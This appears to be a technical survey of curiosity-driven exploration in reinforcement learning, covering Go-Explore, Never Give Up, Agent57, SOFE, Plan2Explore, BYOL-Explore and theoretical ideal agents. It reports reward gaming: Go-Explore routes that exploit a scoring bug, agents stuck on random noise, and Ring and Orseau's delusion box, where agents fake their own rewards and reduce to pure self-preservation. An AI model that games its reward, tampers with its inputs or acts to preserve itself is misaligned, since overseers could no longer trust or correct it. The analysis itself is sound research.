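In 2019, Go-Explore's search completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57 runs, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points continue to appear. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the final policies, which averaged 43,763 points, more than the human expert average of 34,900.

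Go-Explore's scores rose much further with hand-defined cells, which used the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. The table shows average scores from the 2021 paper.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, thumbnail cells | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-defined cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
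| Policy-based Go-Explore, hand-defined cells | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The highest possible score in Pitfall! is about 112,000, and the human world record in Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million. In the robot task, Go-Explore's final policies put the object on the right shelf in 99% of trials.

The main objection to Go-Explore is that loading a saved game makes the problem much easier. Most of the agents it beat had to play from the start each time and deal with randomness throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues replied in 2019 that there is no reason not to use saved states when only the final policy has to deal with randomness, as when engineers train a robot in a simulator before using it in the real world. They limited their claims to such problems, excluding those in which an agent has to learn in an environment it can't reset.

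They replied more fully with the policy-based version in the table's last row. It trains a policy to reach a chosen cell by following the best known sequence of cells, so it never loads a saved game. It still beat earlier methods and the average human in both games. During exploration, the trained policy discovered over four times as many cells as random actions did.

Go-Explore can work without saved games, as the policy-based version shows, but saved games do seem to help a great deal. With the same kind of cells, the version that used saved games scored about 18 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much in Pitfall!, although the policy-based version was still improving when training ended. The policy-based version's results also depended on cells that people had designed for each game.

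Saved games can also produce routes that no policy could learn to repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a busy highway. If it can save its progress after every lucky step, it will eventually get through the traffic. This route is shorter than the one over a nearby bridge, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. But a robot that tried it in new traffic would fail.

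### Never Give Up: a bonus that resets

Badia and colleagues, at DeepMind, kept the curiosity reward but changed how it fades. Never Give Up (NGU) multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares the current observation with what the agent has seen earlier in the same episode, and starts afresh when the next episode begins. The other fades slowly over the whole of training. The reward is

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

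where $\alpha_t$ is the lifelong factor. The episodic part is a count bonus with an approximate count:

$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat n_t} + c}, \qquad \hat n_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} K(\phi_t, \phi_{(i)})$$

Here $\hat n_t$ is the approximate count, $\phi_t$ is the inverse-dynamics feature vector of the current observation $x_t$, $\phi_{(1)}$ to $\phi_{(k)}$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours among the feature vectors of the episode's earlier observations, and $c$ is 0.001. The similarity function $K$ equals 1 for identical features and about 0.001 for features as far apart as typical neighbours.

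The lifelong factor comes from random network distillation:

$$\alpha_t = 1 + \frac{\text{err}(x_t) - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}$$

where $\text{err}(x_t)$ is the predictor's error, and $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the running mean and standard deviation of such errors. The table gives an example with ten neighbours.

| Observation | Episodic part | $\alpha_t$ | Factor used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New in this episode, very unfamiliar overall | 9.9 | 4 | 4 | 39.6 |
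| New in this episode, familiar from earlier ones | 9.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Seen four times in this episode, familiar overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The factor never falls below 1, so a familiar room gives a reward of 9.9 again at the start of every episode. In the two-maze example, the agent would always have a reason to walk through the west maze, which would take it back to the unexplored half. The episodic part also makes the reward more predictable, because the same sequence of observations gets the same episodic reward early and late in training, apart from drift in the learned features. Badia and colleagues gave the agent's network a memory and the previous intrinsic reward as an input to help it follow how the reward changes within an episode.

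A bonus that never disappears keeps influencing the policy. To deal with this, NGU trains a single network to represent 32 policies, each with a different weight $\beta$ on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. Badia and colleagues report the scores of the policy with $\beta = 0$, which is trained without the bonus but can still benefit from what the network learns from the more exploratory policies.

Never Give Up first tested its bonus in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step and ended the episode if the agent touched them. An agent with learned features explored each branch as far as it could before turning back. With random features, or with RND alone, the agent learned to avoid the walls but didn't explore this way. It could keep earning reward by moving back and forth, because the new colours made every frame look different.

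### What each half of the bonus contributes

In the Atari experiments, each agent played for 35 billion frames, with three runs per game. All the agents in the table use R2D2 as their base agent. The scores are averages, and most are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| RND bonus | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
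| NGU, one policy, episodic part only | 3,000 | 15,200 | 40,600 |
| NGU, one policy | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 |
| NGU, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, most of the gain came from the lifelong factor, and the full method did no better than RND with the same base agent. In Pitfall!, the episodic part was essential. The average was higher without the lifelong factor, but this difference is uncertain because the score of 15,200 had a spread of 9,400 between runs.

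Badia and colleagues suggest three reasons why the lifelong factor may have hurt performance in Pitfall! Many of its rooms look alike, so a new one isn't very surprising. A timer on the screen creates false novelty. RND agents also tend to linger near danger, and Pitfall! has many hazards. Even so, the full agent visited an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 of them before it reached its first reward.

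*First return, then explore* lists the best earlier Pitfall! score as zero because it counts only tests with sticky actions. NGU's tests didn't use them, so NGU's and Go-Explore's scores are not directly comparable.

Researchers have continued to combine the two time scales. *ELEMENT* (2024) rewards states that are far from their nearest neighbours among all the states the agent has visited, and also states that occur in episodes with varied experience. It measures the lifelong distances with a fixed encoder, so the features don't drift as NGU's do.

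### Agent57

NGU beat the human benchmark in 51 of 57 Atari games but did very badly in others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) traced some of these failures to the bonus and reproduced the problem in a small room with a coin that gives 1 point and ends the episode. A policy that maximizes score should go straight to the coin, but a policy that maximizes novelty gets more reward by avoiding it and visiting every other square. A single network estimated values for both policies, and as the weight on the bonus increased, the score-maximizing policy stopped learning to collect the coin.

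Agent57 uses separate networks to estimate the future game score and the future bonus. In the game Surround, where capturing the opponent also sends the player back to the start, this change raised the agent's score from the level of random play to nearly optimal.

The second addition was a controller that chooses one of 32 combinations of bonus weight and discount factor before each episode. It tries different combinations and favours those that have produced high game scores in recent episodes. In several games, including Gravitar, Agent57 began with exploratory policies and shifted towards ones that pursue the game score as training went on. The agent can therefore explore less when exploring stops improving the score, even though the bonus never runs out.

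The third change was to train the network's memory on sequences twice as long as before, which helps it connect actions with much later rewards. The table compares Agent57 with other agents. Scores are percentages of the human benchmark, and scores above human level count as 100% in the capped average. MuZero plans with a learned model of the game.

| Agent | Games above human level | Capped average | Uncapped average |
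|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 100.0% | 4,766% |
| R2D2 with a controller, no bonus | 54 | 96.9% | 5,462% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 94.3% | 4,622% |
| NGU | 51 | 95.1% | 3,422% |
| MuZero | 51 | 89.9% | 5,662% |

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. Curiosity accounts for only part of this. R2D2 with a controller passed human level in 54 games without any intrinsic reward, and its average score was higher than Agent57's when scores weren't capped at human level. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57 was tested under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

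Agent57 passed human level in 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion to pass it in the last one, Skiing, which gives its reward only at the end of a run.

### Adding the counts to the state

These agents work around the changing reward. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) introduces a method that removes the change, called Stationary Objectives For Exploration (SOFE). A count bonus looks unstable only because the agent can't see the counts. SOFE gives the policy the statistics that determine the bonus as an extra input, which makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent sees.

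Suppose there are three positions in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts at B, has three moves, and earns 1 the first time it reaches each of the other two. It can earn the maximum of 2 by going left to A, back to B, and then right to C. But this requires going left on the first visit to B and right on the second, and a policy whose only input is the current position can't distinguish the two visits. An agent that always goes left from B earns 1, and one that chooses at random there earns 1.5 on average.

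Adding a record of visited positions solves the problem:

| Position | Visited so far | Best move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | Left, to A | 1 |
| A | A, B | Right, to B | 0 |
| B | A, B | Right, to C | 1 |

Without the record, a move from B to A sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. With it, the same move from the same position and record always gives the same reward, so the value function has a fixed target.

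The method's drawback is that it enlarges the set of states. The three positions become eight possible combinations, and a large maze has an enormous number of them. The method therefore works only if a neural network can generalise from the combinations encountered in training to the many others. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesise that networks are better at this than at learning from a reward that keeps changing.

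### What the experiments found

The first experiments used mazes of 32 × 32 squares and no extrinsic reward. Agents that saw their visit counts generally covered more of the maze than agents that had the same bonus but couldn't see the counts. To check how the agents used the counts, the researchers gave them false ones that showed every square but one as visited, and the agents headed for that square.

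In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, agents without a bonus never earned any reward. Three of the training algorithms came close to the best possible result only with SOFE. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have learned to count its own visits, but it still did better when given the counts.

The results are less consistent in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and must go right every time to reach the goal. Each move right carries a small penalty, so the immediate rewards favor moving left. The table compares SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains separate policies for exploring and for the task. Scores close to 1 are best, and the DeRL column shows the best of three versions at each size.

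| Grid size | DeRL, best version | SOFE with DQN | SOFE with A2C | SOFE with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With DQN, SOFE was clearly ahead at grid sizes 20 and 30, about level at 10 and 24, and behind at 14. With the other two algorithms, it nearly always failed on the larger grids. The scores also varied a lot; the score of 0.42 at size 30 had a standard deviation of 0.33. A stationary reward evidently doesn't make a hard exploration problem easy by itself.

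### When the statistics are out of reach

SOFE needs a summary that fully determines the bonus, is small enough to use as input to a network, and can be updated from the latest step alone. Visit counts meet these requirements. If an agent gets a larger bonus for states that are unlikely under a normal distribution fitted to its past states, the mean and variance of that distribution meet them too.

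For observations made of pixels, Creus Castanyer and colleagues used E3B, a bonus that generalises counts to feature vectors:

$$b(s) = \psi(s)^{\top} C^{-1} \psi(s)$$

Here $\psi(s)$ is the feature vector of state $s$, and the matrix $C$ summarises the feature vectors seen so far in the episode. If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be $1/n$. The policy received either the whole matrix, with 512 × 512 entries, or only its diagonal. In a set of mazes that changed layout and appearance every episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only when the policy had this input.

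They describe the matrix as the only part of this bonus that changes, but elsewhere they list E3B among the methods whose reward changes because a network's weights change. The matrix gives the policy no information about how the encoder has drifted, so the reward is fully stationary only once the encoder stops training.

In ICM and random network distillation (RND), the part of the reward that changes consists entirely of network weights. To make the reward a fixed function of the state, the policy would have to take in every weight of ICM's forward model and encoder, or of the RND predictor. This still wouldn't meet SOFE's conditions, because each weight update depends on a batch of training data, not just on the agent's latest step. Creus Castanyer and colleagues don't identify a usable summary for either method.

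## Curiosity inside Dreamer's learned world model

Most of the agents described so far find out how new a place is only after visiting it. By the time the policy has learned to return, the model has trained on the place, so the place is no longer new. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, call this retrospective novelty. An agent with a good enough world model can avoid the problem by imagining where a series of actions would lead, estimating how new the result would be, and going there on purpose the first time.

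### Plan2Explore

Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, repeats four steps. It trains a world model on all its experience so far, then trains an ensemble of five small predictors on the same data. Next, it trains an exploration policy on trajectories that the world model generates. Finally, it runs this policy in the real environment to collect more data.

Prediction error is hard to use as a reward in imagination, because there is no real observation to compare the prediction with. Disagreement within an ensemble can be computed from the predictions alone. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor beside a closed door. The five predictors give similar predictions about the corridor but different ones about the room behind the door, so opening the door earns a high imagined reward before the robot has ever opened it. To compare the disagreement reward with a prediction-error reward, Sekar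 and colleagues had to train another network to estimate the error from imagined states.

The world model came from an agent called Dreamer, which summarises its past observations and actions in a recurrent latent state. In the later version, DreamerV3, this state has two parts. The model computes the first, $h_t$, from the previous state and action, and uses it as memory. The second, $z_t$, is a random sample that represents what the memory does not determine. The model infers $z_t$ from the real observation when the agent has one, and samples it from its own prediction during imagination. A decoder learns to reconstruct each observation from the state, which encourages the state to keep the information in the image. The policy then trains on imagined states, without any images being generated.

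Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, with camera images as input. The agents explored for 3.5 million steps without a task reward. They then received one and trained a policy for it entirely in imagination, which makes the test "zero-shot" because the agents get no real practice at the task. The table shows the average over all 20 tasks and the scores on three of them. The Dreamer agent in the last row had the task reward throughout.

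| Exploration reward | Average | Cheetah Run | Pendulum Swingup | Walker Stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 784 | 793 | 331 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 496 | 57 | 459 |
| None (random actions) | 342 | 1 | 17 | 302 |
| Task reward (Dreamer) | 695 | 889 | 829 | 656 |

Sekar and colleagues describe the result as almost matching Dreamer, but the average score is 81% of Dreamer's. Results also vary widely between tasks, and on a few tasks random actions produced better data than Plan2Explore did.

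Planning further ahead clearly improved performance. After a short period of practice, the full agent averaged 644 on eight tasks, compared with 259 for a version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. Exploring without a task also produced a more general model. Dreamer's model, when trained only on making a simulated cheetah run forward, was about as useful for running backward or flipping as one trained on random actions, while Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks.

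### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Plan2Explore's tests covered only a few exploration rewards. Keller and colleagues built 24 into DreamerV3: nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and eleven competency rewards. They combined each with three ways of learning the representation:

- DreamerV3's own method rebuilds the current observation from the latent state.
- NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next observation.
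- R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoder's output for the current observation.

The last two don't rebuild observations, so they need another way to stop the features from becoming constant. Their loss requires each feature to correlate with its counterpart in the target, which a constant feature can't do. It also discourages different features from carrying the same information.

The agents explored for a million steps in 25 simulated movement tasks, taking measurements from the body as input. Keller and colleagues also gave a simulated walker camera images as input and tested a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. In Craftax Classic, a game about gathering resources and crafting tools, the agents saw images and explored for 5 million steps.

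Besides the zero-shot test, Keller and colleagues ran an adaptation test. They kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy, its value function and the reward predictor with new ones. These trained for 5,000 updates while the world model stayed frozen. The whole agent then trained with the task reward for 200,000 steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax. Because the policy started afresh, any benefit came from the model and the data rather than from a previously learned skill.

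### Where the training signal stops

A separate module computes each intrinsic reward from the memory part of the latent state:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = R(u_t, a_t, u_{t+1}), \quad \text{where } u_t = F(\mathrm{sg}(h_t))$$

Here $F$ is an optional network that turns the memory into features $u_t$, and $R$ computes the reward from the features before and after the action $a_t$. Some methods also use stored information, such as a record of past states. The "stop gradient" operator $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged but blocks the training signal from passing back through it.

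The module can therefore train its own predictors but can't change the world model. Without the stop-gradient, a curiosity module could lower its prediction error by making the latent states more uniform and easier to predict. As in ICM, each reward is a fixed number during policy training. Policy training doesn't change the world model either, and the task reward can't change it during exploration. *Physical AI* (2026) warns more generally that a model trained to raise its own predicted reward won't necessarily become more accurate.

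The reward can still influence the world model, but only by changing what data the agent collects. If the reward leads the agent to watch static, the world model trains on that static. The reward is also still non-stationary because the latent state changes as the world model trains, as with the drifting encoder in the crate example.

One of the entropy methods rewards distance from similar states, in the style of an earlier method called APT. Keller and colleagues' version trains its features to make those distances larger, which means it trains part of the representation to increase the reward. It did slightly worse than no exploration phase, with an average gain of −1.7%. A related method, Proto-RL, learns its features through a separate prediction task and gained 25.8%. This is only suggestive evidence against training features to raise a reward, because the two methods also differ in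 how they sample features.

### Which rewards built useful models

Curiosity was the strongest family overall. Keller and colleagues ranked the 24 rewards in six settings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the four best in each family, using the representation that suited that family best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. Averaging only the best four somewhat favours curiosity over entropy, because there were nine curiosity methods and only four entropy methods. It doesn't explain why competency came last, since that family had eleven methods.

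The adaptation result is the average gain over nine settings: the walker with body measurements, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three representations. The gain is the pretrained agent's score after practice minus the score of an agent that started from scratch and practised equally long, as a percentage of a fully trained agent's score. For example, if the pretrained agent scores 288.5, the agent that started from scratch 200, and the fully trained agent 500, the gain is 17.7%.

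| Simpler reward | Average gain | More elaborate relatives | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 17.7% | ICM | 12.8% |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% | MAX | 18.0% |
| | | CIG | 10.7% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |

Plain prediction error uses the latent state as it is, while ICM adds features trained to identify the agent's action. C-TeC compares the present with a randomly chosen later state, and MAX and CIG estimate information gain from an ensemble in more complex ways. Keller and colleagues conclude that added complexity often doesn't help when the world model already has good features. But the methods differ in their settings as well as their complexity, and a gap of 4 or 5 percentage points between averages of nine varied settings is weak evidence about how any two methods compare.

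The most striking result came from Never Give Up in Craftax, with the representation that reconstructs images. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, the pretrained agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. But the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps in total, because it had first explored for 5 million steps without a task reward. Pretraining therefore saves effort overall only if steps without a task reward are easier to collect, or if the same model is reused for several tasks.

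Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up helped because its memory of recent and lifelong novelty complements the model's own memory. This is hard to judge from their version, because its memory of recent states covered at most the 15 steps of each imagined sequence used to train the policy, whereas the original compares each observation with everything earlier in the episode.

The rankings also change with the setting. In Craftax without practice, plain prediction error did especially well, but even the best agent reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. On the 25 movement tasks, several rewards produced agents that matched one trained on the task. Competency rewards did much worse with images than with body measurements. In the robot kitchen, random network distillation produced an agent that opened the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards produced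 one that could open the hinged cabinet.

All these environments are simulated, and every agent used a form of Dreamer. Many of the rewards are also adaptations of the published originals. *InDRiVE* (2025) extends the range of tasks to simulated driving, where it compares disagreement, ICM and random network distillation, but it also uses DreamerV3.

### Too much practice in a frozen model

Training a policy in imagination uses no real experience. To test whether more of it is better, Keller and colleagues took seven of the best rewards and gave the task policy 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates in imagination before it began training in the real environment.

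For the walker with images, more imagined training improved both the initial score and the score after practice. In Craftax, the initial score rose until 50,000 updates and then stopped rising. The agent also adapted less well the more it had trained in imagination, and much less well at 500,000 updates.

Keller and colleagues think the model simulated familiar situations accurately but the next stages of the game poorly. Suppose an agent has often gathered wood but rarely made a stone pickaxe. Its model simulates wood-gathering well, so a policy trained in it for a long time becomes very good at gathering wood. When real practice starts, the policy keeps gathering wood and collects little of the data the model needs to learn about stone.

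This explanation is plausible, but the policies differed in more than their number of updates. The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates were new and trained in a frozen model. The one with 500,000 updates was kept from the exploration phase, so it had trained while the model was still changing. The drop between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is therefore better evidence that training in a frozen model causes harm.

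Robot policies trained inside a learned video model face a related problem. In *WoVR* (2026), the model's errors build up over long imagined sequences. The model sometimes shows a success that would not have happened in reality, and training then reinforces the actions that led to it. *WoVR* starts the imagined sequences close to the critical moments of a task, which leaves fewer steps for errors to accumulate. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another remedy, feeding the new policy's experience back into the model, because a fixed model fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

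A curious policy like Plan2Explore's deliberately seeks out situations that the world model predicts poorly. This works because the agent then visits those situations in the real environment, and the model trains on the data it collects. If the model is frozen, its errors remain, and further training can only fit the policy more closely to them.

### BYOL-Explore: one loss for the model and the reward

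Keller and colleagues kept the reward from shaping the representation directly. In *BYOL-Explore*, by contrast, researchers at DeepMind used a single prediction loss to train the agent's encoder and world model and also as its intrinsic reward.

A recurrent network summarises the past and rolls the summary forward $k$ steps, using the actions the agent actually took. From the result, $b_{t,k}$, a predictor $g$ guesses the features of the observation at that time. The loss is

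$$\ell_{t,k} = \left\lVert \frac{g(b_{t,k})}{\lVert g(b_{t,k})\rVert} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{f_{\text{target}}(o_{t+k})}{\lVert f_{\text{target}}(o_{t+k})\rVert}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

The target encoder, $f_{\text{target}}$, is a slowly updated copy of the agent's encoder. After each update, its new weights are 99% of its old weights plus 1% of the current encoder's. Both vectors have length 1, so only their directions matter. The raw reward for an observation is the sum of the losses on all earlier predictions of it, made up to eight steps before in the Atari experiments. The agent can compute this reward only after it receives the real observation, so it measures novelty retrospectively in Sekar and colleagues' sense, even though it has a world model.

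The table gives average scores on ten Atari games that are hard to explore. A score of 100 means human level, and higher scores count as 100. All the agents also received the game score.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 |
| BYOL-Explore, policy and world model separate | 80.8 |
| Random network distillation | 78.3 |
| No intrinsic reward | 63.4 |
| ICM | 57.4 |
| BYOL-Explore, target encoder never updated | 6.8 |

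In the main version, the policy and the world model share an encoder and a recurrent network, so training the policy also changes the features used to compute the reward. Keller and colleagues' design prevents this. Sharing helped here, as the second row shows, but Keller and colleagues did not include BYOL-Explore among their 24 rewards, so neither study tests which design is better in general.

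The last row shows how much the agent depends on learned targets. When the target encoder kept its random starting weights, the agent did far worse than one with no intrinsic reward. This may be because the reward was poor, or because predicting random features degraded the network that the policy shared.

Learned targets also mattered in eight 3D tasks that required the agent to handle objects. BYOL-Explore did well on five of them without human demonstrations, while random network distillation and ICM scored nothing on most. Random features were enough for the one task that mainly required moving around.

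### Why the features don't become constant

BYOL-Explore's loss, like that of ICM's forward model, would be zero if the encoder gave every observation the same features. ICM prevents this with its inverse model and Dreamer with its decoder, but BYOL-Explore has neither.

The researchers' explanation is that the target encoder starts out random, so the agent first learns to predict random features of the future. This trains the agent's own encoder to keep information that helps with prediction. The target encoder slowly takes on this information, and its features become more useful to predict.

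In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) analyse a simpler case mathematically. Suppose the predictor is linear and the agent halves all its features. The prediction and the target both halve, so the squared error falls to a quarter of its value, although the agent has learned nothing. Ordinary training would keep shrinking the features, and the error with them, towards zero. With a stopped gradient, the update treats the target as fixed, so halving the features would only make the predictions too small.

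Their proof also requires the predictor to be the best possible one for the current features at every moment. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of state $x$, $P$ the linear predictor, and $e = P\phi(x) - \phi(y)$ its error on the next state $y$. The matrix $\Phi$ has one row per state and one column per feature, and $\dot\Phi$ is its rate of change. The best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)e^\top] = 0$. Training then gives

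$$\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\,e^\top\big]\,P = 0$$

Therefore $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes. The columns of $\Phi$ can rotate, but their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. If every state had the same features, all the columns would lie along one line, which can't happen if they start at right angles.

Tang and colleagues checked this in 100 small random environments with two features each. When they removed the stopped gradient or added noise to the best predictor, the two features began to align. The analysis assumes a fixed policy and a separate row for each state, and it leaves out BYOL-Explore's slow copy. A real predictor is also never the best possible one, especially when the policy keeps looking for situations that the predictor predicts badly. The proof explains how training can avoid the shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that a large agent will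 avoid it.

### Random outcomes

BYOL-Explore avoids constant features but is still vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) tested it in a maze where doing nothing covered the view with random pixels, and the agent kept doing nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game score, it made almost no progress.

Their repair lets the agent use hindsight. After each step, a network produces a vector that describes whatever was unpredictable about the outcome, and the world model then reconstructs the outcome using this vector. After a coin toss, the vector can record "heads", so an agent that has learned how coins behave makes no error and gets no reward. The network could also copy the whole outcome into the vector, which would remove the reward for learnable things too. A second loss therefore penalises any information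 in the vector that is related to the earlier state and the action.

With this change, the agent explored most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge despite sticky actions, and it did as well as the original agent when there were no sticky actions. Jarrett and colleagues ran each of these tests three times. They also reported improvements in most of ten hard Atari games, but they ran each game only once.

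## Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

The curiosity rewards in Plan2Explore and BYOL-Explore depend on what a neural network has learned, so when an agent misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the network caused the problem. Theorists have avoided this ambiguity by studying agents with unlimited computing power and exact probabilities. They can often work out from the definition of a reward whether such an agent would cheat to get it.

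### A prior over every computable environment

The best-known of these ideal agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment $\nu$ gets a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a 10-bit shortest program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit shortest program gets about one in a million, so simple environments get more weight but complicated ones aren't ruled out.

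After each observation $o$, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w_\nu(ho) = w_\nu(h)\,\frac{\nu(o \mid h)}{\xi(o \mid h)}, \qquad \xi(o \mid h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(o \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, including the action just taken, and $\xi$ is the agent's overall prediction, a weighted average of all the environments' predictions. Environments that predicted the observation better than $\xi$ gain weight, and the others lose it.

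When the agent plans, it takes into account what it will learn along the way. Suppose slot machine A pays 0.5 on every pull, while machine B pays either 1 on every pull or nothing on every pull, and the agent assigns a 40% probability to B paying 1. With one pull left, A is better. With ten pulls left, the agent can try B once and then use whichever machine is better, which earns an average of 0.4 + 9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 6.7, compared with 5 from A.

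This approach assumes that the true environment is on the list, as Aslanides explains in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates these agents. It also needs more computation than any real machine could do.

### A device for choosing what to see

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what such agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a short program $d_t$ for the box. If the world sends the observation $o_t^e$, the agent receives

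$$o_t = d_t(o_t^e)$$

At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can then reprogram it to show a perfect score, a blank screen or anything else, regardless of what is happening in the world. Ring and Orseau meant the box as an abstraction of real shortcuts, such as an agent reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

They compared four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions, which take the place of the reward.

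| Agent | What gives it utility | What the box offers | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal in its observation | The maximum reward at every step | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, once | The shortest sequence that meets the goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | A sequence that is easy to predict | Yes |
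| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many environments as possible by a fixed future time | Almost nothing, once the agent knows how the box works | Not consistently |

Let $P$ be the reward-seeking agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Declining it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds when $\bar r = 0.5$. The agent can leave the rest of its observation unchanged, so it still sees the world while it gives itself rewards.

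The goal-seeking agent halves the value of a goal for each step needed to reach it. Suppose a single picture of a finished bridge would satisfy its goal, and building the bridge takes ten steps. The box is then the better option if $P$ exceeds $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%.

The prediction-seeking agent makes roughly $\log_2(1/\rho)$ mistakes before it identifies something with prior weight $\rho$. Suppose environments with a delusion box have a total weight of 1/16, and the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent makes about 4 mistakes before it concludes that it has a box, but would make about 1,000 before it identified the true environment. It can avoid most of the remaining mistakes by programming the box to output something predictable.

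With the same numbers, the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all environments still consistent with its history. The programs it writes for the box cannot reduce this total below 1/16, because every environment with a box would respond to them in the same way. Observing the world can reduce it towards $2^{-1000}$. The agent may try the box to find out how it works, but if it used the box constantly, it would miss almost everything it could learn from the world.

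### What Ring and Orseau proved

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as proved theorems. The calculations for the first two agents are sound if the agent thinks a box is likely enough, but they assume it has already explored enough to think so. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior, so it might never discover that it has a box.

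Ring and Orseau's argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment and acts to maximise the utility a learning agent would have. They expect the learning agent to end up behaving similarly but don't show it. They nonetheless state in their discussion that, of the four learning agents, only the knowledge-seeker avoids using the delusion box constantly.

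Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can overwrite. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then only has to stay intact so that it can keep using the box. In a simplified case, they argue that its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They argue that this isn't true of the knowledge-seeker, since survival alone provides nothing new to learn, but they make this argument for a related agent that gets utility from wrong predictions. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

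### Hibbard's alternative

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments aren't complete proofs, but he mainly objects to the knowledge-seeking agent as a remedy, because its aim is very specialised and people will want to build agents that do other things. He also notes that the results apply to agents whose utility depends only on what they observe. A person who cares about her dogs doesn't become happier about them by watching a film of healthy dogs, because she cares about the dogs in her mental model of the world.

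Hibbard proposes letting the agent learn a model of its environment and then defining utility in terms of that model. In one of his examples, three on/off switches follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them goes the wrong way. The agent sees two of the switches and gets utility when its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with values it chooses. If it did this for 100 steps, there would be only a 37% chance that the pattern had run without an error, and its guesses about the third switch would get worse. Hibbard proves that this agent won't use the box.

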